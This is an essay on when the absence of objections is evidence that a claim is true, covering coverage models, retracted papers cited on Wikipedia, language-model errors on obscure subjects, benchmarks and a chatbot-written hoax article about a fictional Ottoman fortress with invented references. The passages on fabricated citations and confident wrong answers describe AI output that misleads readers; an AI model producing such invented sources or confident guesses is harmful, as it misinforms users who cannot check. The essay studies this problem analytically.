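Most people who read a false claim never see it refuted, and they may reason that if it were false, somebody would have said so by now. This is often a sound inference. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* (2022), the philosopher Sanford Goldberg points out that anyone who has not heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can assume it is still standing. But he also describes a friend who denied that extreme poverty had fallen sharply around the world, reasoning that he would have heard about it. Poverty had fallen sharply, but the news media had paid little attention.

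### Goldberg's five conditions

Goldberg discussed this kind of reasoning at length in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In his account, it depends on whether a person's community includes people who would discover and report facts of the relevant kind. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list the five conditions he sets. Applied to errors, they are roughly these:

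1. Some people follow claims of this kind.
2. Those people would reliably find an error and report it.
3. They have had enough time to do so.
4. The person making the inference has come across no such report.
5. That person would have come across one if it existed.

All five conditions hold for Lincoln's year of birth, but for the date of a treaty that ended an obscure border war, a reader can be sure only of the fourth.

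Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that absence of evidence is evidence of absence where coverage is good. Their argument requires that, for a high proportion of claims, a source provides evidence for a claim if and only if the claim is true. A reader has to decide which claims to count, because a source may meet this requirement for one set of claims and fail it for another. Wikipedia might meet it for biographies in general but not for biographies of obscure composers.

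*Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy 2026) applies Goldberg's idea to trust in experts. Levy argues that laypeople can assume experts would already have dealt with any good objection, provided that experts take such objections seriously and change their minds when they should, and that these changes are widely reported. Some philosophers hold that laypeople can trust experts only if the experts publicly answer even bad objections. Levy replies that laypeople could not judge the answers either.

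Levy accepts that the last condition fails on esoteric subjects. Suppose a video argues that the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini happened around 2500 BCE, about nine centuries earlier than the accepted date. Levy could not dismiss this claim by arguing that he would have heard about it, because he has no reason to think the media would report a change of opinion about Santorini. The same goes for small details of famous subjects, such as the exact limits of an estimate of global warming. He considers this a minor restriction because he still expects the media to report changes of opinion on the broad claims that public policy depends on. The restriction matters more to a patient with a rare disease, whose decisions may depend on claims that few people follow.

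People also cannot tell from their own reasoning whether coverage is good. Levy notes that someone who relies on coverage to dismiss a bad objection may reason in just the same way as someone who relies on it to dismiss a good one. A reader of Croatian Wikipedia could have found the lack of objections reassuring while administrators were blocking editors who objected.

### How much silence adds

A statement such as "if this were false, someone would have said so" is rarely true without exception, so it helps to work with probabilities, as the philosopher Stephens does for missing evidence in general. Let p be the probability that a claim is true before anyone considers the silence, and let c be its coverage. If true claims never draw objections, the probability that an unchallenged claim is true is

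p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

Suppose a reader sees 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true, so that p is 0.9. If coverage is 0.95, other people will have caught 95 of the 100 false claims. That leaves 905 unchallenged claims, of which 99.4% are true. If coverage is 0.02, which can look the same to the reader, people will have caught only two false claims. Of the 998 claims left, 90.2% are true, so the lack of objections barely raises the reader's original estimate.

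People sometimes object to true claims, as when Wikipedia's editors flag real articles as hoaxes, and this makes silence less informative. If people challenge half of false claims and none of the true ones, silence raises the probability that a claim is true from 90% to 94.7%. If they also challenge 30% of the true ones, silence raises it only to 92.6%. If they challenge true and false claims equally often, silence is not evidence either way.

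A complete absence of objections may even count against a claim. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show that unanimous support for a hypothesis can lower confidence in it, because unanimity may mean that the whole process of gathering evidence has failed. Their examples include legal evidence and tests of whether a number is prime.

The lack of objections to a claim is stronger evidence that it is true when its talk page has other comments, such as questions about wording, because they show that somebody has read the page. Suppose half of all pages have attentive readers, who catch 95% of errors and leave some harmless comment on 80% of pages, whether or not there is an error. Nobody checks or comments on the other half. If a claim was 90% likely to be true beforehand and nobody has challenged it, it is now 99.4% likely to be true if the page has harmless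 comments, but only 91.4% if the page has no comments at all.

### Estimating coverage from readers

Nobody can observe coverage directly, but the five steps of correction give a way to estimate it. Suppose one reader in 100 can tell that a claim may be wrong, one in ten of those checks it, and one in ten of those acts on the result. Then one reader in 10,000 will correct the error. If readers act independently, the chance that all of them miss it shrinks by the same proportion with each new reader. This gives

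c = 1 − exp(−rate × time),

where the rate is the number of readers a day multiplied by the share who can tell, check and act.

| Readers a day | Share who would correct the error | Coverage after ten days | Coverage after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 42% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3% | 99.6% |
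| 3 | 1 in 10 | 95% | almost 100% |

In this model, three specialists reading a page each day protect it as well as 3,000 ordinary readers. If a popular page on a niche topic has 3,000 readers a day, but only one in a million would correct an error, the error is very unlikely to be corrected within ten days.

The formula leaves out the fifth step, in which the correction must reach the place where the claim appears. On Wikipedia, the person who acts can usually edit the page, so the correction appears there at once. For a copy on another website, coverage must be multiplied by the chance that the correction reaches it. If that chance is 50%, coverage cannot exceed 50%, however many people read the original.

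### Easy errors and hard errors

Hoaxes do not fit this model well. The model implies that traffic should strongly affect how long a hoax lasts, but Kumar and colleagues found only a weak link between the two.

The model fits better if some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose there are 1,000 errors, of which 900 are easy to catch and 100 are hard. Each day, readers have a 50% chance of catching each easy error and a 0.1% chance of catching each hard one.

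| Days since the errors appeared | Errors left | Average chance of detection on the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 45% |
| 5 | 128 | 11% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 98 | 0.1% |

The average detection rate of the remaining errors falls because readers remove the easy errors and leave the hard ones, even though no individual error becomes harder to catch. If detection is continuous and each error has a constant detection rate, the average falls at a speed equal to the variance of the remaining errors' rates, so it keeps falling until those errors are all equally hard to catch.

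Someone who knew only the first day's average would badly overestimate coverage. At a constant 45% a day, two or three errors would be left after ten days, but in this example 100 remain.

Suppose these 1,000 errors are scattered among 9,000 true claims. If a claim draws no objections for ten days, the probability that it is true rises from 90% to 98.9%, mostly because readers would have caught an easy error by then. Readers then need almost two more years to halve the number of errors left. On a niche topic, nearly all errors may be hard from the start, so ten days without objections would be weak evidence that a claim is true.

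The model also assumes that readers act independently, which is not quite true. If readers have the same gaps in their knowledge, ten thousand of them may catch few errors that the first hundred missed.

### Retracted papers that stay on Wikipedia

A hoax can survive because of a failure at any of the five steps, so it is hard to study the last step separately using hoaxes. Retracted papers come closer to isolating it. A journal retracts a paper, or formally withdraws it, because of error, misconduct or some other problem. By then, somebody has found the problem, checked it and published the result. The news still has to reach the Wikipedia pages that cite the paper, and an editor there has to respond.

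Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 citations of 833 retracted papers across 900 pages of the English Wikipedia. Editors had added 608 of these citations before the paper was retracted, and 237 afterwards without mentioning the retraction in the text. For the remaining 336, the Wikipedia article stated from the start that the paper had been retracted. Shi and colleagues suspect that the editors who added the 237 used old PDFs or copied references from other works, and so never saw the retraction notice on the journal's website.

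The researchers counted a citation as repaired when an editor removed it or put a visible warning in the article's text. A notice in the reference list did not count, because many readers never look there. They began timing each citation once the paper was both retracted and cited. They excluded 83 citations that editors had corrected before the retraction and followed the other 762 until October 2024. Editors repaired 484 of those.

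The median time to repair was 1,344 days (3.68 years). It was 228 days in the physical sciences, 724 in the social sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 (more than seven years) in the life sciences. One citation had gone unrepaired for 16.7 years.

Shi and colleagues also estimate that 67.3% of the citations were still unrepaired after 1,000 days. If both this figure and the median are right, the repair rate about doubled after the thousandth day, whereas a mixture of easy and hard cases would make repairs slow down over time. A wave of automated notices might explain the increase.

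The study compared the rates at which editors repaired citations with different features. A ratio of 2 means that, at any given moment, editors were repairing citations with a particular feature at twice the rate of otherwise similar citations without it.

| Feature | Ratio of repair rates |
|---|---|
| Flagged by RetractionBot | 2.34 |
| Paper free to read | 1.68 |
| Article presented the paper as controversial when first citing it | 1.63 |
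| More mentions on Twitter before the clock started | 1.62 |
| Page in more Wikipedia categories | 1.27 |
| More citations in academic papers | 0.85 |
| More people had edited the page | no clear difference |

For numeric features, such as citations, the ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation, measured on a logarithmic scale for most of them. The Twitter association weakened over time.

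RetractionBot compares Wikipedia's references with a database of retractions and adds a notice to the reference list. Editors can then learn of a retraction without knowing the field or following the journal. This probably helps explain the faster repairs, though an observational study cannot prove it. Citations of highly cited papers were repaired more slowly, which may mean that editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative, even after the journal has withdrawn it.

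A retraction does not prove that the sentence citing the paper is false. Only about half of the retractions in the sample were for fraud or error, counting each retraction once for every page that cited the paper. Others were for problems such as plagiarism or disputed authorship, and the findings of those papers may be correct. The delay is therefore better evidence of how slowly public corrections reach Wikipedia than of how long false claims last.

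In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, Laura Kurek, a doctoral candidate who studies Wikipedia, called the delay substantial but noted that retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million scientific papers that Wikipedia cites. Shi replied that the low share only reflects how rare retractions are in science. Both points are correct, but Kurek's concerns p in the formula, since a cited paper is very unlikely to have been retracted, while Shi's concerns c. A reader can reasonably trust a typical citation, but should not take the lack of a warning as evidence that somebody has checked it.

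### Do enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow?

Programmers have an optimistic saying about public scrutiny: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". It comes from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay by the software developer Eric Raymond about open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Raymond called it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system. The saying means that with enough testers and developers, someone will quickly notice almost any problem, and the solution will be obvious to somebody.

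Good evidence shows that reviewing code finds bugs. Having many users also helps, because they run a program on machines and for purposes its developers never considered. A user whose program crashes knows something is wrong without reading any code, and can report it to someone who understands the cause.

But adding reviewers brings diminishing returns. Robert Glass, a software engineer, called Linus's law a fallacy. He cited a lack of evidence for it and research in which reviewers beyond the first two to four found additional bugs at a much lower rate.

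Some serious bugs in widely used open-source software have also lasted for years. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read private data from web servers' memory. It was in released versions for about two years before it became public in April 2014. Much of the internet relied on OpenSSL, yet the project was receiving only about $2,000 a year in donations. Shellshock, a flaw in the command program Bash, was about 25 years old when it became public later in 2014.

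Ordinary users had no reason to notice either flaw, because the software appeared to work. Millions of people used OpenSSL every day, but very few checked its code for security problems. After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation started a programme to fund neglected projects, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. This was a sensible response because, despite its many users, the project needed people whose job was to look after the code.

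Shi and colleagues tested the saying on Wikipedia and found no clear link between how many people had edited a page and how quickly it was repaired. Extra editors may still make a difference, and the result does not cover readers. By the researchers' rough count, pages citing retracted papers without a warning in the text had received over 250 million views, although most of those visitors probably never reached the citation.

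Whether the saying is true depends on how many eyeballs are "enough". In the simple model, if one reader in N would correct an error, it takes about 3N readers to have a 95% chance that someone does. At one in 10,000, that is 30,000 readers. At one in a million, it is three million, and a page with three readers a day would need more than 2,700 years to reach that number. If none of the readers can tell that the claim is wrong, no number of them is enough.

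### When an AI answer has one reader

Many answers from AI chatbots have only one reader. In the model, the coverage of such an answer is the chance that this reader will recognise, check and report a mistake. Coverage does not rise over time, because nobody else reads the answer.

Someone who asks a chatbot a question is less likely than a random reader to spot a mistake in the answer. A public page on an obscure treaty may attract a historian who already knows the treaty's date, but someone who asks a chatbot for the date usually does not know it. If users catch one error in 20, the lack of an objection raises the probability that an answer is true from 90% to 90.5%.

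Private answers also keep one person's discovery of an error from helping others. Suppose 1,000 people need the same date, and one in 100 would notice that it is wrong. If they all read the same public page, about 100 people on average will see the mistake before somebody corrects it, and everyone after that will see the right date. If each of them gets the wrong date privately from a chatbot, about ten will notice and 990 will not. An AI company could pool users' complaints to reduce this difference, but it would still have to check them, since users sometimes object to correct answers.

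Some questions are exceptions because the user soon finds out whether the answer was right. A programmer can run a chatbot's code, and a traveller will discover that a recommended restaurant has closed. These errors resemble software crashes. The wrong treaty date is more like Heartbleed, since the student who copies it into an essay may never see any sign of the error. If a company treated every answer without a complaint as correct, its estimate of the chatbot's accuracy would be least reliable for questions like the one about the treaty.

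## Are AI systems wrong most often where fewest people check?

A user who asks a chatbot about an obscure treaty will probably not notice a wrong answer, so it matters how often the answers are wrong. Language models learn facts from text, and people usually write little about a subject that few of them know. A model therefore has little to learn from on the same subjects where few people could correct it.

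A subject with few written sources may still have many people who can check a model's answers. Everyone in a village may remember the year its bridge collapsed even if nobody wrote it down, so a model could easily get the year wrong and hundreds of people could correct it. But in subjects such as history, science and law, people who know something tend to publish it, so where there are few written sources, there are probably also few people who can check.

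### Why rare facts produce more errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation that extends a result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). The explanation concerns pretraining, in which developers adjust a model until it generates text much like the huge collection they train it on. This produces a base model, which developers train further before release.

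A base model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns that carry over from one word to another. Birthdays have no such pattern, so knowing many of them does not help anyone work out another. Suppose the training text states birthdays 1,000 times, with 800 of those statements about people whose birthdays come up repeatedly, such as Einstein, and 200 about people whose birthdays appear only once. The share of statements giving a birthday that appears exactly once is then 20%.

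Alan Turing devised a method that uses the share of examples that appear only once to estimate the chance that the next example from the same source will be new. If the model states birthdays in the same proportions as the source of the text, about 20% of them should belong to people whose birthdays were not in the text. Each of these people has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so almost all the model's guesses about them will be wrong, and its error rate will be about 20%. The errors need not concern the 200 people who appeared once, since a good model may reproduce their birthdays correctly. Their number indicates how many other people the text left out.

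Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. If s is 20%, E is 364 wrong dates, N is a billion and δ is zero (perfect calibration), the error rate must be at least 18.9%. If N is a million instead, the guaranteed minimum is 7.7%.

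A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they give a 30% chance of rain. The proof needs only a weak version of this. The answers to which the model assigns more than a certain probability must together make up about the same share of its output as of the training text. Pretraining tends to produce this match, because if the shares differed, simply rescaling the model's probabilities could improve it.

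The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions come up as often as they do in the training text. Relaxing the first two assumptions would tend to raise the error rate. Relaxing the third could raise or lower it, since people may ask chatbots mostly about famous subjects or mostly about things they cannot find elsewhere. Finally, the proof assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, but real facts are often less arbitrary. A model that has never seen a treaty's date may still get close to it based on when the signers lived.

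Experiments suggest that small language models often lack rare facts altogether. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so researchers can see how highly it ranked the correct answer when it confidently gave a wrong one. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that for Mistral-7B, the correct answer had a median rank of 6 on a test of common facts and 42 on a test of rare ones.

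### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues say that errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never say anything false. Developers can also train a model to decline when it is unsure, but the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a model with a 10% chance of being right averages a tenth of a point by guessing and gets nothing by declining. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

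One proposal is to tell models in advance how much a wrong answer will be penalized. A test might ask for an answer only if the model is more than 90% confident, then give one point for a correct answer and take off nine for a mistake. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, describes a modest step in this direction by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It now bases 10% of its main index of AI models on factual accuracy and 5% on how rarely a model answers wrongly when it does not know.

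### Accuracy on famous and obscure subjects

*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2023 that found models were more accurate about popular subjects, and tests whether this is still true. The researchers asked GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, and two small open models to describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and cars. A program split each description into roughly 25 to 30 claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The researchers grouped the subjects by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages. The table shows the share of GPT-5's claims in English that the program found support for.

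| Subject and evidence | Most viewed | Middle group | Least viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, own page only | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| Rivers, with other pages | 66% | 60% | 53% |
| Disasters, own page only | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Disasters, with other pages | 76% | 72% | 62% |
| Cars, own page only | 77% | 72% | 63% |
| Cars, with other pages | 67% | 64% | 59% |

GPT-5 did worse on obscure subjects in every row, and the two small models' scores fell by 40% to 57% between the most and least viewed groups when the checker used only a subject's own page. But the checker counted any claim it could not confirm as an error, and an obscure river's page may be too short to confirm a true claim. When the checker could also use pages from a Wikipedia search, the gap for GPT-5 shrank by nearly half. The smaller gap is not a clean estimate either, because the extra pages lowered the scores for famous subjects,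 probably by crowding out more useful passages.

The gap can look much smaller when the prompt leaves open which facts a model gives. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models for all the facts they could give about a subject and checked the answers against Wikipedia and other web pages. For GPT-5.4, the sources supported 76% of its claims about the least popular subjects and 79% of those about the most popular. Coverage differed more, as its answers included 24% of the facts in the sources on the least popular subjects and 39% on the most popular.

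A model writing freely can omit facts it would get wrong, but a specific question may require one of them. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from the Arabic Wikipedia. They asked each question eight times in Arabic and eight times in English, and classed a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the usable answers were right. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the tenth of facts about the most viewed subjects, every model failed on at least 58%.

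These were not the strongest models available, and the strongest would presumably recall more of the facts. Google's Gemma-4 model with 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) recalled nearly twice as many as the version with 12 billion, but it still failed to recall at least 80% of them. Letting the smaller version reason before answering raised the share it recalled in Arabic from 6.5% to 9%.

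The models also largely failed on the same facts. If two companies' models both failed to learn a fact because hardly anyone had written about it, a user who doubts one model's answer will gain little by asking the other.

### Has the gap closed?

Models now answer far more specialist questions correctly than they did a year ago. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests them with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and engineering. The questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert in the field would know the answer. Models must answer from memory, without web search, and are instructed that declining is better than being wrong. The best accuracy on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the test rose from 39% in November 2025 to 67% in autumn 2026.

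Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a newer version of the test, leaves out questions that had become too easy. The shares in this table are calculated from the published scores, which come from the original test for the 2025 models and the newer one for the 2026 models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% |
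| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, which declined to answer much more often. A user who cannot check the answers may prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, even though it gave fewer correct answers.

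These scores show that models have improved, but they don't separate famous subjects from obscure ones. Comparisons by popularity still show that models know less about obscure subjects. Whether models also make more errors on those subjects depends largely on how often they decline to answer.

A small difference in error rates can also have large consequences if few people check. Suppose a model adds 1,000 claims about famous subjects and 1,000 about niche topics to public web pages, and 3% of the first group and 6% of the second are wrong. If readers catch 95% of the errors about famous subjects and 2% of those about niche topics, one or two errors will remain in the first group and 59 in the second. The model is only twice as likely to be wrong on a niche topic, but about 40 times as many errors remain.

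### When models decline to answer

Two models with the same knowledge can have very different error rates. On the test in *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama was wrong on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer more often. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which would make them frustrating to use.

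The balance can also shift between versions of a model and with the amount of reasoning. Anthropic reports that, without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. When Giordano and Razniewski raised Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high, the number of subjects on which it gave no facts fell from 90 of 500 to 15. It covered more of the facts in the sources, but the share of its claims that the sources supported fell from 85% to 77%.

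Models seem to find it easier to tell that something is invented than that it is obscure. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models about made-up artworks and research papers, and about real but little-known ones, such as works by minor artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models tended to decline questions about the made-up items and answer wrongly about the real ones. The researchers suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training text, while a real but obscure one may leave just enough for a model to attempt an answer.

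Even so, models often treat invented subjects as real. GPT-5.4 stated facts about 22 of the 100 nonexistent things on Giordano and Razniewski's list, and Llama 4 Scout did so for 91. The wording of the question also matters. In *PhantomBench* (2026), six mostly older models made up a meaning 33.4% of the time when asked what a nonexistent concept meant, but were wrong only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Someone who comes across an unfamiliar term is more likely to ask what it means than whether it exists.

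### Other languages

GPT-5 scored lower in Chinese than in English in Braslavski and colleagues' study. For the least viewed rivers, the checker found support for 35% of the model's claims in Chinese and 50% in English. Some of this difference comes from the checking. When the researchers tested their method on translated claims that people had already judged, the score was 7.8 percentage points lower than the one based on those people's judgments. Chinese Wikipedia also has less material for confirming claims.

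How often a model declines to answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge can depend on the language of the question. Aijaz and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B declined in 51.5% of such cases in Arabic but only 5% in English. All five models they tested declined more often in Arabic. Someone who has learned when to trust a model in one language may therefore misjudge it in another.

A stronger model handled a similar problem cautiously. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. One test asked questions in 12 languages about facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model was wrong on 12.1% of these questions and unsure on 55.2%. On a set of 100 difficult questions, it was correct on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong. It made fewer errors on the single-language facts, although it knew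 fewer of the answers. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in other ways, but it shows that a model can know fewer of the answers in an area without making more errors there.

### What web search adds

A model with web access can look up what it never learned. OpenAI reported that, with browsing enabled, 4.5% of the claims its 2025 model GPT-5-thinking made on ordinary ChatGPT traffic were wrong. But ordinary users presumably ask mostly about things that many web pages cover.

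Fan and colleagues asked the models harder questions in law, research, medicine and programming, and told them to cite sources. For the first three fields, the table shows the share of claims whose cited source did not exist or did not support them. For programming, it shows the share of answers containing an invented package, function or similar item.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
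|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% |
| With web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% |
| With web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% |

A true claim can fail this test if the model cited the wrong source. Search helped a great deal in research and medicine but had little effect on GPT-5.2-thinking's answers about law.

Search was also much better at preventing fabricated references than failed verifications. On the research questions, it cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 39% to 7%, but 29.5% of the model's claims still included something that was not in the source. For GPT-5.2-thinking, 52% of claims did. Fan and colleagues suggest that many web pages repeat a paper's title, while the details appear only in the full text, often in a PDF that the models could not open.

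AI systems probably do make more mistakes on many niche topics, where few people check their answers. A search may show a model that a source exists but not what it says, and the model then guesses the rest. Someone who checks the citation only by searching for the title can miss the mistake, as with Zhemao's citation of a paper on modern mining. If a search finds only one page on the subject, the model may repeat that page, as Google and ChatGPT did with Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking.

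Half of the research questions were about papers with 5 to 30 citations and half about papers with more than 1,000, but the averages in the table combine the two groups. A direct test would compare similar questions that have many, few or no good pages available.

### When the model knows more than the reviewer

A model can make many mistakes on niche topics and still know more about them than anyone available to review its answers. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the newer AA-Omniscience questions correctly from memory. A specialist might beat it on one of the 42 topics, but hardly anyone could beat it on all of them. So an editor who has never heard of an obscure law case should not assume that the model invented it.

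*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) gives more direct evidence. The researchers had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles and examined a random sample of 1,000. Of these, 433 were on subjects that Wikipedia does not cover, and the researchers found usable evidence on the web for 311 of those. In these 311 articles, 57.6% of the claims were true, 0.6% were false and 41.8% were impossible to verify. For subjects with a Wikipedia article, 1.2% of claims were false, so the known error rate was lower on the more obscure subjects.

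Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not state more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that the test cannot verify the model's accurate claims about them. That may be right, but an invented detail about an obscure subject would also be impossible to verify, since no page would contradict it. The error rate would be 0.6% if all the unverified claims were true and 42.4% if they were all false. The evidence also leaves out the 122 subjects for which the web had nothing usable, where invented details would be hardest to detect.

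Researchers can reach opposite conclusions depending on how they count such claims. Braslavski and colleagues counted them as errors and found a large gap between famous and obscure subjects. Saeed and Razniewski counted them separately and found no increase in known falsehoods.

### The questions that nobody asks

Researchers need known answers to test a model, so they choose subjects with good sources that are easy to find. Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, lists 426,449 rivers. Only 40,914 have an English Wikipedia article, and excluding very short articles leaves 17,783. Braslavski and colleagues sampled from these 17,783 rivers, about 4% of all the rivers listed, because they had no reference for checking a model's claims about the rest. Giordano and Razniewski's "least popular" subjects also all had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters.

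The error rate on the remaining rivers could be higher, because models were trained on less text about them, or lower, if models usually decline to describe them. It is just as uncertain for languages such as Greenlandic, where fluent speakers would have to write and mark the test. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that current testing practices hide failures on rare knowledge and make it harder to hold anyone accountable for them.

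AI companies have private tests that might cover some subjects that few people check, but outsiders often cannot tell. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details" of its internal test for made-up claims. The report did not state how many questions the test contained.

Sometimes one particular person can easily find the correct answer. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a researcher in Sweden, asked 29 models about his own life and marked their answers from memory. He also reports that strong models could detect the known errors fairly accurately. One biography is far too small a sample to give a general error rate, but a historian of an obscure border war could test models on that war in the same way, without first spending a week in an archive.

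## Do reviewers catch what AI makes up?

Expert reviewers missed most errors long before anyone used AI to write papers. Medical editors measured this by planting errors in papers, as Magnus and others had done in Wikipedia articles. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the British Medical Journal (BMJ) had accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers and received 221 reports, which mentioned two of the eight weaknesses on average. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no clear difference to this number.

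*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) reports a larger test with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers, with nine major and five minor planted errors in each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some had training between papers, which helped only slightly. Reviewers most often found a flaw in how a trial assigned patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with under 40% of the rest.

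Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If each reviewer independently has a 29% chance of finding an error, the chance that at least one of three finds it is 64%. The true figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors. But a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may not list the others, and the journal will still reject the paper.

These reviewers worked in medicine and could find the errors by reading the paper carefully. A fabricated reference may look normal on the page, so reviewers have to look for the cited work to catch it.

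### A fortress with 22 references

For most of 2023, Wikipedia had an article on Amberlihisar, a fictional Ottoman fortress on a hill above the Turkish city of Trabzon. Wikipedia's editors keep a copy of the deleted text, which is about 2,000 words long. According to the article, Mehmed the Conqueror built the fortress in 1466, a Persian army besieged it in 1536, and a Russian army did so for six months in 1877 and 1878. The fact box lists the site as open to the public.

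Anyone living in Trabzon could have said that no such fortress overlooked the city. But few residents would have had a reason to read about it in English, and most of the article's readers lived elsewhere.

The Amberlihisar article has more varied references than the Bicholim conflict article, citing 22 works in English, Turkish and Russian, mostly with page numbers. Two are attributed to Jane Hathaway and Leslie Peirce, who are real historians of the Ottoman Empire, but the titles are invented. Another cites a Turkish general's real memoirs for a speech about ruined walls that he cannot have made about this fortress. The Bicholim hoaxer had to make up three books and keep citing them, whereas a chatbot can produce 22 references in a few seconds.

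A careful reader might have noticed some odd features in the text. It contains guesses about things that a historian with a source would know. After the first siege, the Ottomans' measures "likely included" repairing any damage, and construction "likely" took several years. The text also quotes a Russian officer called Captain Ivan Petrovich, a first name and patronymic without a surname. A specialist would have found larger mistakes. The Russians did not besiege Trabzon in the war of 1877–78, and the "new model" army that supposedly replaced the garrison's janissaries disbanded in 1807, nineteen years before the sultan abolished the janissaries.

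Wikipedia editors have since learned to recognise the style. According to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, several of them noticed unnatural writing in articles and reproduced it with ChatGPT. They then founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, which uses common AI catchphrases to find suspicious pages. The Amberlihisar article contains several likely examples, such as "a testament to the military might of the Ottoman Empire". An editor can use such phrases to decide which pages to check, but must look elsewhere to find out whether the fortress existed.

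### Wiki Education's audits

Amberlihisar is a single case that somebody caught. A review by Wiki Education is a better guide to ordinary AI-written articles. This non-profit teaches students and other newcomers to edit Wikipedia, and brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. Its staff used Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-written, to check all 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 6%, all dating from after ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

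Wiki Education expected to find many fabricated references in the 178 flagged articles. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, its January 2026 report, found them in only 7%, or about 12 articles. The rest cited real and relevant sources, but more than two thirds of the flagged articles, at least 119, failed verification, meaning that the cited sources did not support the text. In most of the 178, nearly every cited sentence failed.

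A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than a fabricated reference, because the reviewer has to read the source instead of just searching for its title. Suppose an article cites 30 works, and each takes one minute to search for and 20 minutes to read the relevant passages. Searching for all of them would take half an hour, while reading the passages would take ten hours. Many of the works may also be in print only or behind a paywall.

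Even a reviewer who has the cited book may have to read all of it to prove that it doesn't support a claim, while one sentence is enough to prove that it does. Even then, the reviewer doesn't know whether the claim is false. Wiki Education's staff found that most of the text they ended up removing had looked acceptable on a quick reading.

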